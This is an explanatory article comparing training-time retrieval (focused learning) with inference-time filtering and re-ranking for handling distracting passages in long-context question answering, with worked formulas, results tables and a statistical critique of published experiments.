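# Training-time versus inference-time retrieval for resisting distracting text in long-context question answering

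## What distracting text is, and the two places to deal with it

Long-context question answering is the task of answering a question from a text of thousands of words that contains the answer. Language models often get such questions wrong because the text also contains passages that look relevant but are not. Take the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" A passage giving the date as 12 February 1809 is a **gold passage**, one that contains evidence needed for the answer. Any passage that does not help is a **distractor**. A paragraph about a college basketball tournament is a random distractor, and few models would take a birth date from it. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more troublesome example, a sentence stating that Robert Todd Lincoln, the president's eldest son, was born on 1 August 1843. It contains the right surname and a birth date,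 but for the wrong person. Such a passage is a **hard distractor**, also called a hard negative in the literature on search.

The sentence about Robert Lincoln is true, and a careful reader can dismiss it, but a passage with a planted false answer may contain no sign of the change. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of distraction. Its hard negatives are passages that a search system ranked highly but that lack the answer, while its misleading passages are gold passages in which the experimenters replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. Unaltered passages also vary in how distracting they are, which Amiraz and colleagues measure as the probability that a model answers from an irrelevant passage when it should abstain.

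There are two places to deal with distractors. **Inference-time filtering** shortens the context before it reaches the model. **Training-time retrieval** uses a search system, or human labels of the gold passages, only to build training data, so that the model can later handle the full context without retrieval. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Distraction in Long-Context Language Models by Focused Learning*, argue for the training-time approach because search systems sometimes drop the crucial passage.

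### Readers, retrievers and re-rankers

The **reader** is the model that takes in the context and writes the answer. It receives the passages and the question as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current readers are transformers, networks whose layers repeatedly apply an operation called attention. Attention updates each token's representation with a weighted mixture of the representations of earlier tokens, with weights that depend on their content. The reader then produces the answer one token at a time. Ideally a distractor receives little weight, but no step removes it from the sequence. Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026), in *UNREAL*, call this selection by weighting implicit and internal, in contrast to the explicit, external selection of a search system.

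The question usually comes last, so the model has already processed every passage when it reaches the question. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested putting the question both before and after the material. In an artificial lookup task with 300 pairs of random identifiers, this raised the worst-case accuracy of one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo from 45.6% to 100%, but it made very little difference on questions over real documents. Telling a useful passage from a lookalike, the difficulty that matters here, seems to be separate from matching a string exactly.

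A **retriever** scores chunks of text against a question and returns the k chunks with the highest scores. A chunk may be a sentence, a paragraph or a block of a fixed number of tokens. A dense retriever passes the question and each chunk through an encoder, a network that turns text into a vector, and uses the cosine similarity of the two vectors as the score. The older method BM25 needs no neural network. It counts the words that the question and chunk share and gives rare words more weight. In a dense retriever, a chunk's vector does not depend on the question, so the system can compute it once and store it, which makes searching millions of chunks practical. The drawback is that the encoder never processes the question and the chunk together.

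A **re-ranker**, usually a cross-encoder, takes the question and one passage as a single input and outputs a relevance score. This is more accurate but slower than processing them separately, so in practice it runs only on a shortlist. Amiraz and colleagues, for example, apply theirs to the retriever's top 20 passages. The new order can determine which passages are kept, or only where each one goes in the context.

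When the passages come from an outside collection such as Wikipedia, this arrangement is called **retrieval-augmented generation** (RAG). The same method works on a single long document cut into chunks. Kinderman and colleagues regard the two as the same operation at different scales, with hundreds of chunks in a prompt and millions in a corpus.

Fine-tuning leaves the input alone and changes the reader's weights, the numbers that fix how it computes. Each training example contains a context, a question and a reference answer. The training procedure measures how much probability the model gave to each correct next token and adjusts the weights to raise it, which amounts to minimising

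loss = −Σ log P(next token | all tokens before it).

If the training contexts are full of distractors and the reference answers never come from them, a model can lower its loss by ignoring the distractors. A retriever can make this training signal more explicit by marking the chunks that matter. Wu and colleagues use one to build a second copy of each example with the other chunks masked out, then train on both copies. The retriever isn't needed after training.

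A filter has to run for every question, but it works with any reader, including one that a company offers only through a paid interface. Fine-tuning requires access to the reader's weights and a supply of training questions, and its benefit may hold **in-domain** (on the kind of data used in training) but not **out-of-domain** (on other kinds). If a filter removes the gold passage, the reader cannot recover it. Fine-tuning leaves that passage in the context, along with any text that might distract from it.

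### One long document or many passages

Experiments on distraction use two kinds of task. One is the single-document task, in which the context is one continuous text. Qasper and QuALITY are the standard examples.

*A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) introduces Qasper, a set of 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on natural language processing. Practitioners wrote the questions after seeing only a paper's title and abstract, and other practitioners answered them from the full text and marked the evidence. Among answerable questions whose evidence is all text, 55.5% have evidence in more than one paragraph, and no commonly named section, such as "Introduction" or "Experiments", contains more than half of the evidence. The usual score is **F1**, which gives partial credit for words that the model's answer shares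 with the reference answer.

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY*, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions on stories and magazine articles that average 5,159 tokens. They wanted questions that people could not answer by skimming. They gave one group of annotators 40 seconds to search each text and five more seconds to choose an option, and classed a question as hard if most of that group got it wrong. About half of the questions (49.9%) were hard by this test. A person searching for keywords under a time limit is a reasonable proxy for a simple retriever, so filtering should work poorly on the hard questions.

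It is less clear how much of the text the questions need. Raters who had read the whole text judged that 26.1% of the hard questions and 21.7% of the easy ones required at least a third of it. By that judgment, a smaller part would be enough for roughly three quarters of the questions, although the raters agreed poorly with one another on this point. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark that reuses some of the stories, also reports that extracting paragraphs is enough for most QuALITY questions. A good filter is therefore more likely to work on this dataset than the dataset's design suggests.

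In multi-document tasks, the experimenter assembles the context from separate passages. Liu and colleagues took 2,655 queries from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers marked in Wikipedia. They combined the one paragraph that answers each query with the Wikipedia passages that a retriever scored as most relevant among those without the answer, so the distractors are hard by design. Wu and colleagues made a similar set with up to 50 documents and scored it by **exact match** (EM), which requires a full match with the reference answer.

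*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains questions that need two gold paragraphs, and mixes those two with eight distractors chosen by word overlap with the question. One question asks which band the singer of the rock group Mother Love Bone, who died shortly before its album "Apple" came out, had belonged to earlier. One paragraph identifies the singer as Andrew Wood, and the other connects Wood with the band Malfunkshun. A filter that keeps only one of these paragraphs removes a fact needed to reach the answer.

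The two sorts of task differ in how closely the parts of the context are related, rather than in length. In Wu and colleagues' training sets, the average context is 5,913 tokens for Qasper, 7,190 for QuALITY and 8,163 for the padded Natural Questions. A paragraph from the middle of a research paper may refer to "the second baseline", defined two pages earlier, and a retriever that fetches only that paragraph misses the definition. The rest of the paper is also on topic, so it contains hard distractors, such as the same measurement reported for another model. Wikipedia passages mostly make sense by themselves, and the experimenter can choose how many to include, how hard they are and where to put the gold passage.

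That control makes the test less realistic. In *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared hiding a fictional biography among other fictional biographies with hiding it in unrelated text. As the tasks became harder, models found the biography more easily in unrelated text than among similar biographies. The density of distractors also limited performance separately from context length. A model that does well with unrelated text may therefore do worse on a real document of the same length.

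### Lost in the middle

A 2023 study by Liu and colleagues drew wide attention to these failures by showing that accuracy depends on where the gold document appears in the context. They moved the gold document through a context of 20 documents and kept everything else the same. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly with the gold document first, 53.8% with it tenth and 63.2% with it last. The model scored 88.3% with the gold document alone and 56.1% with no documents (closed-book), so it did slightly worse with the gold document in tenth place among 19 distractors than with no documents at all. Replacing the retrieved distractors with random ones raised every model's accuracy, but accuracy still depended on position.

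The effect has since become smaller and its pattern has changed. With contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, *HELMET* (2024) found that models favour the most recent text and often do better with text in the middle than at the start. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document design with current models. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. They padded the context with random documents, so the result is weak evidence about hard distractors. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work in which the bias becomes marginal in practical retrieval systems, because position affects distracting passages as much as gold ones.

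Large numbers of documents still reduce accuracy. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini-3-flash had to name the relevant document among those in its context. Its first choice was right for 95.0% of queries with 500 documents and for 16.2% with 10,000.

### When filtering wins

Whether to filter comes down to a trade between two kinds of error, and a short formula captures it. Let **recall**, r, be the share of questions for which the needed gold passages survive the filter. On those questions the reader works from a short context and has accuracy a_s. On the remaining questions the gold passage is lost, and accuracy is g. The filtered system therefore scores r × a_s + (1 − r) × g overall. Without the filter the reader has the full context and scores a_L. As long as a_s is greater than g, filtering wins when

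r > (a_L − g) / (a_s − g).

Invented numbers show how the threshold moves:

| Case | a_s | g | a_L | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained reader | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Training lifts a_L only | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Training lifts a_s as well | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Untrained reader, worse when the gold passage is lost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

In the first row, a filter breaks even if it keeps the gold passage two-thirds of the time. An eight-point improvement on the full context raises the break-even rate to 0.84, which a retriever may not reach on difficult questions. In the third row, training also improves the reader on short contexts, which restores part of the filter's advantage. If training raised a_L to a_s, even a perfect filter would not improve accuracy, though it would still save computation.

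The 2023 figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo provide realistic values for this threshold. If the filter returns a single document, a_s is 0.883, and if losing the gold document is no worse than having no documents, g is 0.561. The filter then needs a recall of 0.61 when the gold document is first in the full context and 0.22 when it is last. When the gold document is tenth, the threshold is below zero, so any filter would do better than the full context.

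The assumption about g is optimistic, because a filter that misses the gold passage still passes on whatever scored highest, and g can then fall below closed-book accuracy. In Kinderman and colleagues' tests on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, the reader scored 29.9 EM with no context and 57.5 with only the gold chunks. With the top five chunks from any one of three weaker retrievers, it scored between 28.2 and 29.1. Those averages include questions for which the retriever found the evidence, so accuracy was very probably lower on the questions for which it didn't.

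The value of g is not close to zero either. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that that year's strong models answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time when the context did not contain enough information to settle the question. The models also often gave a wrong answer when they should have abstained. The formula counts a wrong answer and an abstention as equally bad, although a wrong answer is worse for a person relying on the system.

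For questions with several gold passages, strict recall counts a success only if the filter keeps all of them. If it keeps each of two passages 90% of the time, independently, recall is 0.81. But a model can sometimes answer correctly without one of them. According to *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), a model that read one paragraph at a time reached 67.08 F1 on HotpotQA with its eight distractors, about as good as the best systems at the time. In such data, g averages over cases where the filter drops only some of the gold passages and cases where it drops them all, and it can be fairly high.

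Recall and a_s also both depend on k, the number of passages the filter keeps. A larger k lets through more gold passages but also more distractors, so r rises while a_s tends to fall. When Liu and colleagues gave reader models more retrieved documents, accuracy levelled off long before recall did. Going from 20 documents to 50 raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by about 1.5 points and Claude-1.3's by about one. On NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the hidden fact share no keywords, Kinderman and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall as they kept more chunks.

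## A direct comparison on the same model: retrieval in training against retrieval when answering

In November 2024, Wu and colleagues at the University of Alberta and Amazon published a comparison of the two remedies on the same questions and the same model, Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023 with seven billion parameters. Later comparisons use newer models and train them with reinforcement learning, but this one is a good place to start because it tests each remedy alone and then both together.

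The researchers trained a plain reader by ordinary fine-tuning on full contexts and a focused reader by their own method, focused learning. The plain reader then answered questions both from full contexts and from contexts that a retriever had shortened.

### How focused learning works

Focused learning makes a second, shorter copy of each training example in four steps:

1. Cut the context into chunks, which are either single sentences or blocks of 500 tokens that overlap by 50.
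2. Score every chunk against the question with Contriever, a dense retriever that takes in at most 512 tokens at a time.
3. Keep the 20 best sentences or the 3 best blocks, in their original order, and put mask tokens (special symbols that stand for missing text) in place of the rest.
4. Add the question and the reference answer at the end, as in the full copy.

Three blocks come to at most 1,500 tokens, about a quarter of an average Qasper paper. The retriever can also search with the reference answer instead of the question, which a filter can't do when the model is answering because the answer isn't known yet. Where people have already marked the evidence, the method needs no retriever. Qasper comes with gold paragraphs, and in the multi-document set the experimenters had inserted the gold document, so they kept it and dropped the others.

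Training minimises the sum of two losses with equal weight:

L = L_LM + L_con

L_LM = −Σ_i [ log P(x_i) + log P(x′_i) ]

L_con = −Σ_i [ log ( exp(sim(h_i, h′_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(h_i, h′_j)/τ) ) + log ( exp(sim(h′_i, h_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(h′_i, h_j)/τ) ) ]

In these formulas, x_i is the full copy of example i, x′_i is its masked copy, and i and j index the examples in a batch. L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss, applied to both copies. It covers the whole sequence, so most of its terms come from the article and only a few from the answer.

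L_con is a contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs of vectors together and pushes other pairs apart. The vector h_i is the model's final-layer representation of the end-of-sequence token of x_i. It can draw on all the earlier tokens because that token comes last. The vector h′_i is the corresponding representation for the masked copy. The function sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a temperature learned along with the weights. The first fraction can be read as the probability of picking the right masked copy for a given full copy from all the masked copies in the batch, and the second as the probability of picking the right full copy for a given masked copy from all the full copies.

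Suppose a full copy has similarity 0.9 with its own masked copy and 0.6 with each of the seven others in a batch of eight, the batch size in this experiment. With the temperature τ at 0.1, the fraction is 0.74 and its contribution to the loss is 0.30. With τ at 1, the fraction is 0.16 and the contribution is 1.82, only slightly better than the 2.08 for a random guess. A low temperature therefore makes the loss sensitive to small differences in similarity.

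Both copies support the same answer, so the loss trains the model to represent them in the same way, with the aim of making it disregard the masked text. However, the two copies end with the same question and answer, and the other copies in the batch belong to other examples, so a model could match the pair from those last few words without learning which chunks matter. A stricter version would compare two masked copies of the same document, one that keeps the evidence and one that keeps only distractors.

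The training was light. Wu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes most of the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They ran 500 steps on Qasper and on QuALITY, about one and a half passes over each training set, and 100 steps on the multi-document set, about half a pass.

### Results on single documents

For the filtered baseline, Contriever always used the question as the query to cut each text down to the same 3 blocks or 20 sentences, and the plain reader answered from those. The focused reader always had the full text at test time, so its rows differ only in how the masked training copies were made.

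| Reader | Context at test, or way of making the masked copies | Qasper F1 | QuALITY accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Full text | 48.65 | 47.17 |
| Plain | Filtered to 3 blocks | 40.54 | 50.14 |
| Plain | Filtered to 20 sentences | 38.62 | 44.63 |
| Plain | Gold evidence only | 47.59 | – |
| Focused | Blocks, found with the question | 51.31 | 47.94 |
| Focused | Blocks, found with the answer | 45.00 | 49.42 |
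| Focused | Sentences, found with the question | 50.60 | 48.56 |
| Focused | Sentences, found with the answer | 45.99 | 51.39 |
| Focused | Gold evidence | 59.62 | – |

On Qasper, filtering lowers the plain reader's score by 8 to 10 points. Focused learning improves on plain training by 2.7 points when a retriever chooses the chunks and by 11.0 when the chunks are gold evidence. On QuALITY, filtering to blocks raises the score by 3.0 points, and the best version of focused learning raises it by 4.2.

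Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to check. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n ).

With QuALITY's 2,086 test questions and scores near 50%, this is 1.1 points. Qasper has 1,005, which gives at most 1.6 points, since the formula tends to overstate the error for a score such as F1 that gives partial credit. (The true figure for Qasper may be slightly higher, because 1,005 is the size of the whole validation split and Wu and colleagues say that they left out unanswerable questions.) For the difference between two readers on the same questions, the standard error is

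SE_diff = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B ),

where ρ is the correlation between their scores, question by question. Readers tend to find the same questions hard, so ρ is usually positive. If it is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is the same as that of a single score, and a difference has to be about twice that size to stand out from chance.

By this test, the 11-point gain from gold evidence and the damage that filtering does on Qasper are both real. The 2.7-point gain from retrieved chunks on Qasper is slightly below the 3.1 points required. On QuALITY, the best focused reader clearly outperforms the plain reader on the full text, but its 1.25-point lead over the filtered reader is about one standard error.

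Even that probably understates the uncertainty, because QuALITY has many questions about each text. The 2,086 questions match the development split described by Pang and colleagues, which has only 115 articles, or about 18 questions per article. A model that misreads one article may get several questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, but raised it by only a tenth on RACE-H, which has about three. If the standard error on QuALITY doubled, the 4.2-point gain over plain training would be borderline too.

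The QuALITY result also depends on picking the best of four versions of focused learning and the best of two filters after seeing the scores. When both approaches search with the question, filtering to blocks (50.14) beats either focused reader (47.94 and 48.56). The training approach scores higher only when it searches with the answer. This advantage is legitimate because answers are available in training, and Pang and colleagues provide independent evidence that such searches find useful text. They used the correct answer as the query in an upper-bound test, and their readers reached up to 78.3% on the extracts, though an extract chosen to resemble the correct option also reveals which option is correct.

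On Qasper, searching with the answer had the opposite effect, and the focused reader scored below plain training. Wu and colleagues inspected the training set by hand and concluded that its questions tend to be more specific than its answers. An answer of "Yes" contains nothing a retriever can match to the evidence, and Dasigi and colleagues report that yes/no answers make up 13.9% of the dataset. Retrieval errors can therefore affect training-time retrieval too. If the kept chunks lack the evidence, the model is trained to produce an answer that its context does not support, which lowered the score here by about three points.

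All the QuALITY scores are low in absolute terms. The best of Pang and colleagues' 2021 models scored 43.3% from the question and options alone, where guessing would give 25%. The comparison is loose because that result came from a different split and used extra training data, but having the story doesn't seem to help a plain reader much if it scores only 47.17%.

### Was the filtered reader a fair opponent?

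The gold-evidence row helps explain why filtering did so badly on Qasper. Replacing Contriever's blocks with the gold paragraphs raised the plain reader's score from 40.54 to 47.59, so most of the loss came from poor selection. Evidence in research papers is hard to find by search. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) reports that BM25 ranks a gold passage first for only 22.7% of Qasper questions, and that questions have an average of 2.1 pieces of evidence.

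Oddly, the gold paragraphs did not help. The plain reader scored 47.59 with only the evidence and 48.65 with the whole paper. In the break-even formula, a_s is below a_L, so even a perfect filter would not be worth using. Wu and colleagues take this as further support for their approach, which keeps the wider context.

That is probably not the whole explanation. Dasigi and colleagues also tested an older model, LED, and its F1 on answers copied from the text rose from 30.96 with the full paper to 54.20 with gold evidence. The result was more likely flat because the plain reader had been fine-tuned on full papers but then had to answer from a few paragraphs. The focused reader saw both long and short contexts in training, although on Qasper it was tested only on long ones.

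A fairer comparison would use a reader fine-tuned and tested on filtered contexts. Pang and colleagues built systems of this kind for QuALITY. Their best one, which chose sentences with a dense retriever, reached 55.4%, higher than any QuALITY score in the 2024 experiment. The split and the training data again differ, so this doesn't show that filtering would have scored higher in that experiment, but it does show that a filter can do well on these stories when the reader has been fine-tuned on extracts.

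### Results with 10 to 50 documents

The multi-document test uses the padded Natural Questions, with the gold document at a random position. Wu and colleagues also tried a third way of using the retriever, re-ranking, which gives the reader every document, ordered from least to most relevant, so that the top-ranked one comes right before the question. Filtering here means keeping only the top-ranked document. They applied both filtering and re-ranking to each reader and scored the answers by exact match.

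| Reader and use of the retriever | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 51.6 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
| Plain, filtered to one document | 45.6 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 45.8 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| Plain, re-ranked | 50.6 | 48.2 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 45.4 | 46.9 |
| Focused | 52.4 | 46.4 | 50.6 | 47.6 | 43.4 | 48.1 |
| Focused, filtered to one document | 50.2 | 49.6 | 46.4 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
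| Focused, re-ranked | 53.6 | 51.0 | 50.4 | 53.6 | 51.6 | 52.0 |

For the plain reader, filtering lowers the score by 6.0 points with 10 documents, makes no difference with 20 and raises it by 6.6 points with 50. The break-even formula describes this trade-off. The filtered reader always gets a single document, so its score stays near 46 however many documents there were to choose from. The unfiltered score falls as documents are added, and filtering helps once that score drops below 46.

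The main comparison is between the focused reader with no retriever, which averages 48.1, and the plain reader with a filter, which averages 46.0. The focused reader is ahead by 6.8 points with 10 documents but behind by 3.2 with 50, so the plain reader with a filter would have scored higher in a test that used only long contexts.

With only 500 test questions, the standard error at any one length is about 2.2 points. This noise probably explains why the focused reader scored 46.4 with 20 documents and 50.6 with 30, since ten more distractors are very unlikely to have helped it. Averaging over the five lengths reduces the error to about 1.0 point if the lengths behave like independent samples, but it stays closer to 2.2 if the same questions are hard at every length. The 2.1-point lead of training over filtering is therefore not established. These errors reflect only the choice of test questions.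 Scores could also vary between training runs, and there is only one score per setting.

#### Both remedies together

The clearest result comes from reading four of the averages as a two-by-two table.

| | Random order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 44.6 | 46.9 |
| Focused reader | 48.1 | 52.0 |

Re-ranking alone adds 2.3 points, focused learning alone adds 3.5, and the two together add 7.4. (The five plain scores average 44.8, not the printed 44.6, but this changes little.) The combined gain is more than three standard errors even on the cautious assumption, so it is the one multi-document improvement that is hard to attribute to chance. It exceeds the 5.8-point sum of the separate gains, but by little more than one standard error at best, so the safest reading is that the two gains add together and neither method makes the other redundant.

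With both in place, adding distractors barely lowers the score. The focused reader with re-ranking scored 53.6 with 10 documents and 51.6 with 50.

#### A filter that keeps one document

Re-ranking and filtering use the same relevance scores, but re-ranking keeps every document, so its recall is 100%. With 50 documents, this did not help the plain reader, which scored 46.6 with only the top document and 45.4 with all of them in ranked order. The focused reader improved from 46.4 to 51.6. It seems to have recovered when the top-ranked document was the wrong one, while the plain reader lost as much from the extra distractors as it gained from having the gold document present.

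Keeping one document is an extreme choice for a filter. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the gold document survived, but Contriever's record on the same questions gives a rough idea. *Unsupervised Dense Retrieval with Relevance-Aware Contrastive Pre-Training* (2023) reports that when Contriever searches all of Wikipedia, a passage with the answer is among its top 5 results for 47.3% of Natural Questions and among its top 20 for 67.8%. The filter had only 50 documents to search, but the same retriever had supplied the distractors, so the gold document had to outrank the passages that Contriever ranks highest. A filter that kept five documents (still only about 800 tokens), or one that used a different retriever from the one that picked the distractors, would probably have lost the gold document less often.

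The filtered rows are consistent with the suspicion that short contexts handicapped the plain reader. Contriever's choice does not depend on the reader, so both readers should have received the same single documents, yet the focused reader averaged 2.4 points more. However, this difference is within sampling error.

### Lost in the beginning

For both readers, the worst position for the gold document depended on how many documents there were. With 10 or 20 documents, they did worst when it was in the middle, as in the 2023 study by Liu and colleagues. With 30 or more, they did worst when it was near the start. Wu and colleagues call this "lost in the beginning" and attribute it partly to the design of Mistral 7B.

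Mistral 7B uses sliding-window attention, in which a token attends directly only to the 4,096 tokens before it. Older text can still affect the output indirectly, because each layer can carry information forward by another window's length. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), in *Mistral 7B*, calculate that this gives a theoretical reach of about 131,000 tokens over 32 layers. The contexts in the multi-document test average 3,300 tokens with 20 documents, 4,900 with 30 and 8,200 with 50. With about 25 or more documents, the question can't attend directly to the start of the context.

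The relay from layer to layer seems to work poorly in practice. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, hid a five-digit number in filler text and asked Mistral 7B for it. The model found the number in all 72 trials that placed it within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 that placed it 4,098 or more tokens away. When they turned off the sliding window without changing the weights, the model found the number at every position they tried in prompts of 8,000 tokens. The filler contained no competing numbers, so distraction can't explain the failures.

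A rough calculation suggests that the window, rather than distraction, could account for the decline from 20 to 50 documents. The calculation assumes that the plain reader scores 45.2, its result with 20 documents, when the gold document is inside the window, and otherwise scores 28.8, which Jiang and colleagues report for Mistral 7B on Natural Questions with no documents. Because the gold document's position is random, it falls inside the window about 84% of the time with 30 documents, 63% with 40 and 50% with 50.

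| Documents | Expected from the window alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 42.0 |
| 50 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The expected scores fall slightly faster than the real ones, even though the calculation assumes that documents beyond the twentieth cause no extra distraction. The calculation is crude, because its score without documents comes from the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may have improved the relay. Still, it means that the crossover, where filtering begins to help, may reflect the point where the context exceeds the window, so a reader with full attention could have a different crossover.

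The benefit of focused learning follows a similar pattern. It is 0.8 points with 10 documents and 1.2 with 20, where the whole context fits in the window, and 5.4, 5.6 and 3.4 at the longer lengths. The method may have taught the model to carry information across windows as much as to ignore distractors. Or it may have helped most at lengths close to those of the training contexts, which were about as long as the 50-document contexts.

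The sliding window can't be the only cause of the position effects. Liu and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has no sliding window, also favours the end of its context. Re-ranking with 20 documents, where the window covers everything, still gained 3.0 points for the plain reader and 4.6 for the focused one. Rerunning the 30- and 40-document tests with the window switched off would help to separate the explanations. Kannekanti and colleagues found that switching it off works up to about 8,000 tokens, but at 16,000 the model produced only repetitive text. Wu and colleagues chose Mistral 7B because they understood it to have been trained on contexts of 32,000 tokens, but Jiang and colleagues list its context length as 8,192, which is about the length of the 50-document prompts.

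### Which parts of the method matter

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of focused learning one at a time. They used gold evidence in the masked copies, so the results don't directly measure the version that relies on a retriever. The Natural Questions scores are for 50 documents.

| Version | Qasper F1 | Natural Questions EM |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.62 | 43.4 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 59.53 | 39.0 |
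| Without mask tokens | 47.07 | 40.8 |
| Plain training | 48.65 | 40.0 |

On Qasper, nearly all of the 11-point gain comes from training on the short copies as well as the full papers, and the contrastive loss adds almost nothing. The simplest version of the method is therefore attractive for anyone who has labelled evidence, because it only requires extra examples and leaves the training procedure unchanged.

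The reason the short copies help is less obvious. They might teach the model which parts of a paper to use. They also train it on every answer a second time, in a sequence where the answer makes up a larger share of the tokens. In a full paper, an answer of about 15 words is well under 1% of what the loss covers. A plain reader whose loss covered only the answers would be a useful control, because it would get the same emphasis on answering without being shown where the evidence is.

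The version without mask tokens counts against the idea that extra practice is enough. It apparently joins the gold paragraphs with no sign that anything is missing, so the model gets the same short examples, but the whole gain disappears. Wu and colleagues suggest that the masks help the model learn to ignore irrelevant text. A 12.6-point drop is a lot to attribute to a placeholder, and it would be good to see this result repeated.

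The pattern is reversed on Natural Questions. With the short copies but without the contrastive loss, the model does no better than with plain training. Adding the loss raises the score by 4.4 points, from 39.0 to 43.4. Each score has a standard error of 2.2, so only this gain is large enough to take seriously, and even it is borderline.

Wu and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that the distractors in the multi-document set are completely unrelated to the question, whereas a research paper is coherent. Their own example makes this hard to accept. The question asks which Indian actor has won the most national awards, and the gold document gives Amitabh Bachchan, with four. The distractors are also about Indian film awards, and one is a hard distractor because it credits the actress Shabana Azmi with five.

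They use the same example to show where each reader's attention goes just before it answers. The plain reader spreads its attention over many of the ten documents, while the focused reader concentrates on the gold one. The contrast is striking, but it comes from a single question, and with ten documents the two readers' accuracy differs by only 0.8 points.

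## Why better retrievers return more distracting passages

If a filter often drops the gold passage, as Contriever's probably did in the experiment on Mistral 7B, using a better retriever or keeping more passages would raise recall. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested whether these changes also raise accuracy. They found that extra passages help only up to a point, after which a strong retriever's mistakes hurt accuracy more than a weak one's. Amiraz and colleagues then measured the harm done by individual passages. Both groups also trained reader models on distracting passages, so their results bear on both training-time and inference-time remedies.

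### Accuracy rises, then falls

Jin and colleagues gave four reader models a growing number of Wikipedia passages for each question in Natural Questions and PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things. They retrieved the passages with either BM25 or e5, a dense retriever. On Natural Questions, e5's top 40 passages included a relevant one for 90% of questions, compared with 73% for BM25. On PopQA, the figures were 85% and 57%.

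With e5, accuracy rose over the first passages and then fell sharply or levelled off, depending on the reader. Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro showed no clear fall. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or slipped a little. The same researchers repeated the test on two sets of medical questions, using e5 and Mistral-Nemo-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

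| Passages | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 31.4 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 39.4 | 32.0 | 35.4 |
| BioASQ | 75.2 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 69.7 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 69.4 |

On BioASQ, the reader did worse with 20 or more passages than with none. On PubMedQA, four extra passages lowered the score by 18 points. All the PubMedQA scores are multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with a test of 500 questions. The standard error would then be about 2.2 points, so the drop is not chance. Each PubMedQA question is built from a single research abstract, so a good retriever probably ranks that abstract first, and the passages after it add little.

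Answers can be better with a stronger retriever even when accuracy falls more steeply. On Natural Questions, Gemma-2-9B (an open Google model) scored roughly 47 to 54% with the stronger retriever, e5, and 28 to 43% with BM25. The fall can also be small. With 5 to 40 passages from e5, Gemma's scores stayed within about three points of one another. Scores for Mistral-Nemo, which can take up to 200 passages, varied by about 14 points.

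Some of the measured decline comes from the scoring. Jin and colleagues give three examples of questions that a reader got right with one passage and wrong with five. In one, the reference answer is "Prenatal development" and the reader changed its answer to "Fetal development", which a person would accept. Another asks for the final season of the TV series *Downton Abbey*. With one passage the reader answered "The sixth series", and with five it gave that series' broadcast dates, which are in the gold passage. The added passages contained many other broadcast dates, and they seem to have changed the kind of answer the reader gave without supplying the wrong answer themselves.

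### The errors of a strong retriever

Adding passages changes both recall and distraction. To separate the two, Jin and colleagues kept recall at 100% by always including one gold passage, then filled the rest of the context with distractors from e5, Contriever, BM25 or random sampling, in shuffled order. Accuracy generally fell as the number of distractors increased, and better retrievers produced more harmful distractors, with e5's the worst and BM25's milder. Gemini-1.5-Pro handled random passages well but not retrieved ones.

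One of the questions is when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria. All five of e5's top distractors are about Nigeria's climate or geography. BM25's top five include passages on the Gulf Stream and the United Kingdom's climate, which share words such as "south", "west" and "wind" with the question.

A retriever scores how well a passage matches the question but doesn't separately check whether it contains the answer. This is probably why better retrievers return more distracting passages. BM25 returns some passages that match only by chance, which a reader model can easily ignore. A dense retriever filters out most of these, so the passages without the answer that still rank highly are on the right subject and often contain the type of thing the question asks for, such as a date or a name.

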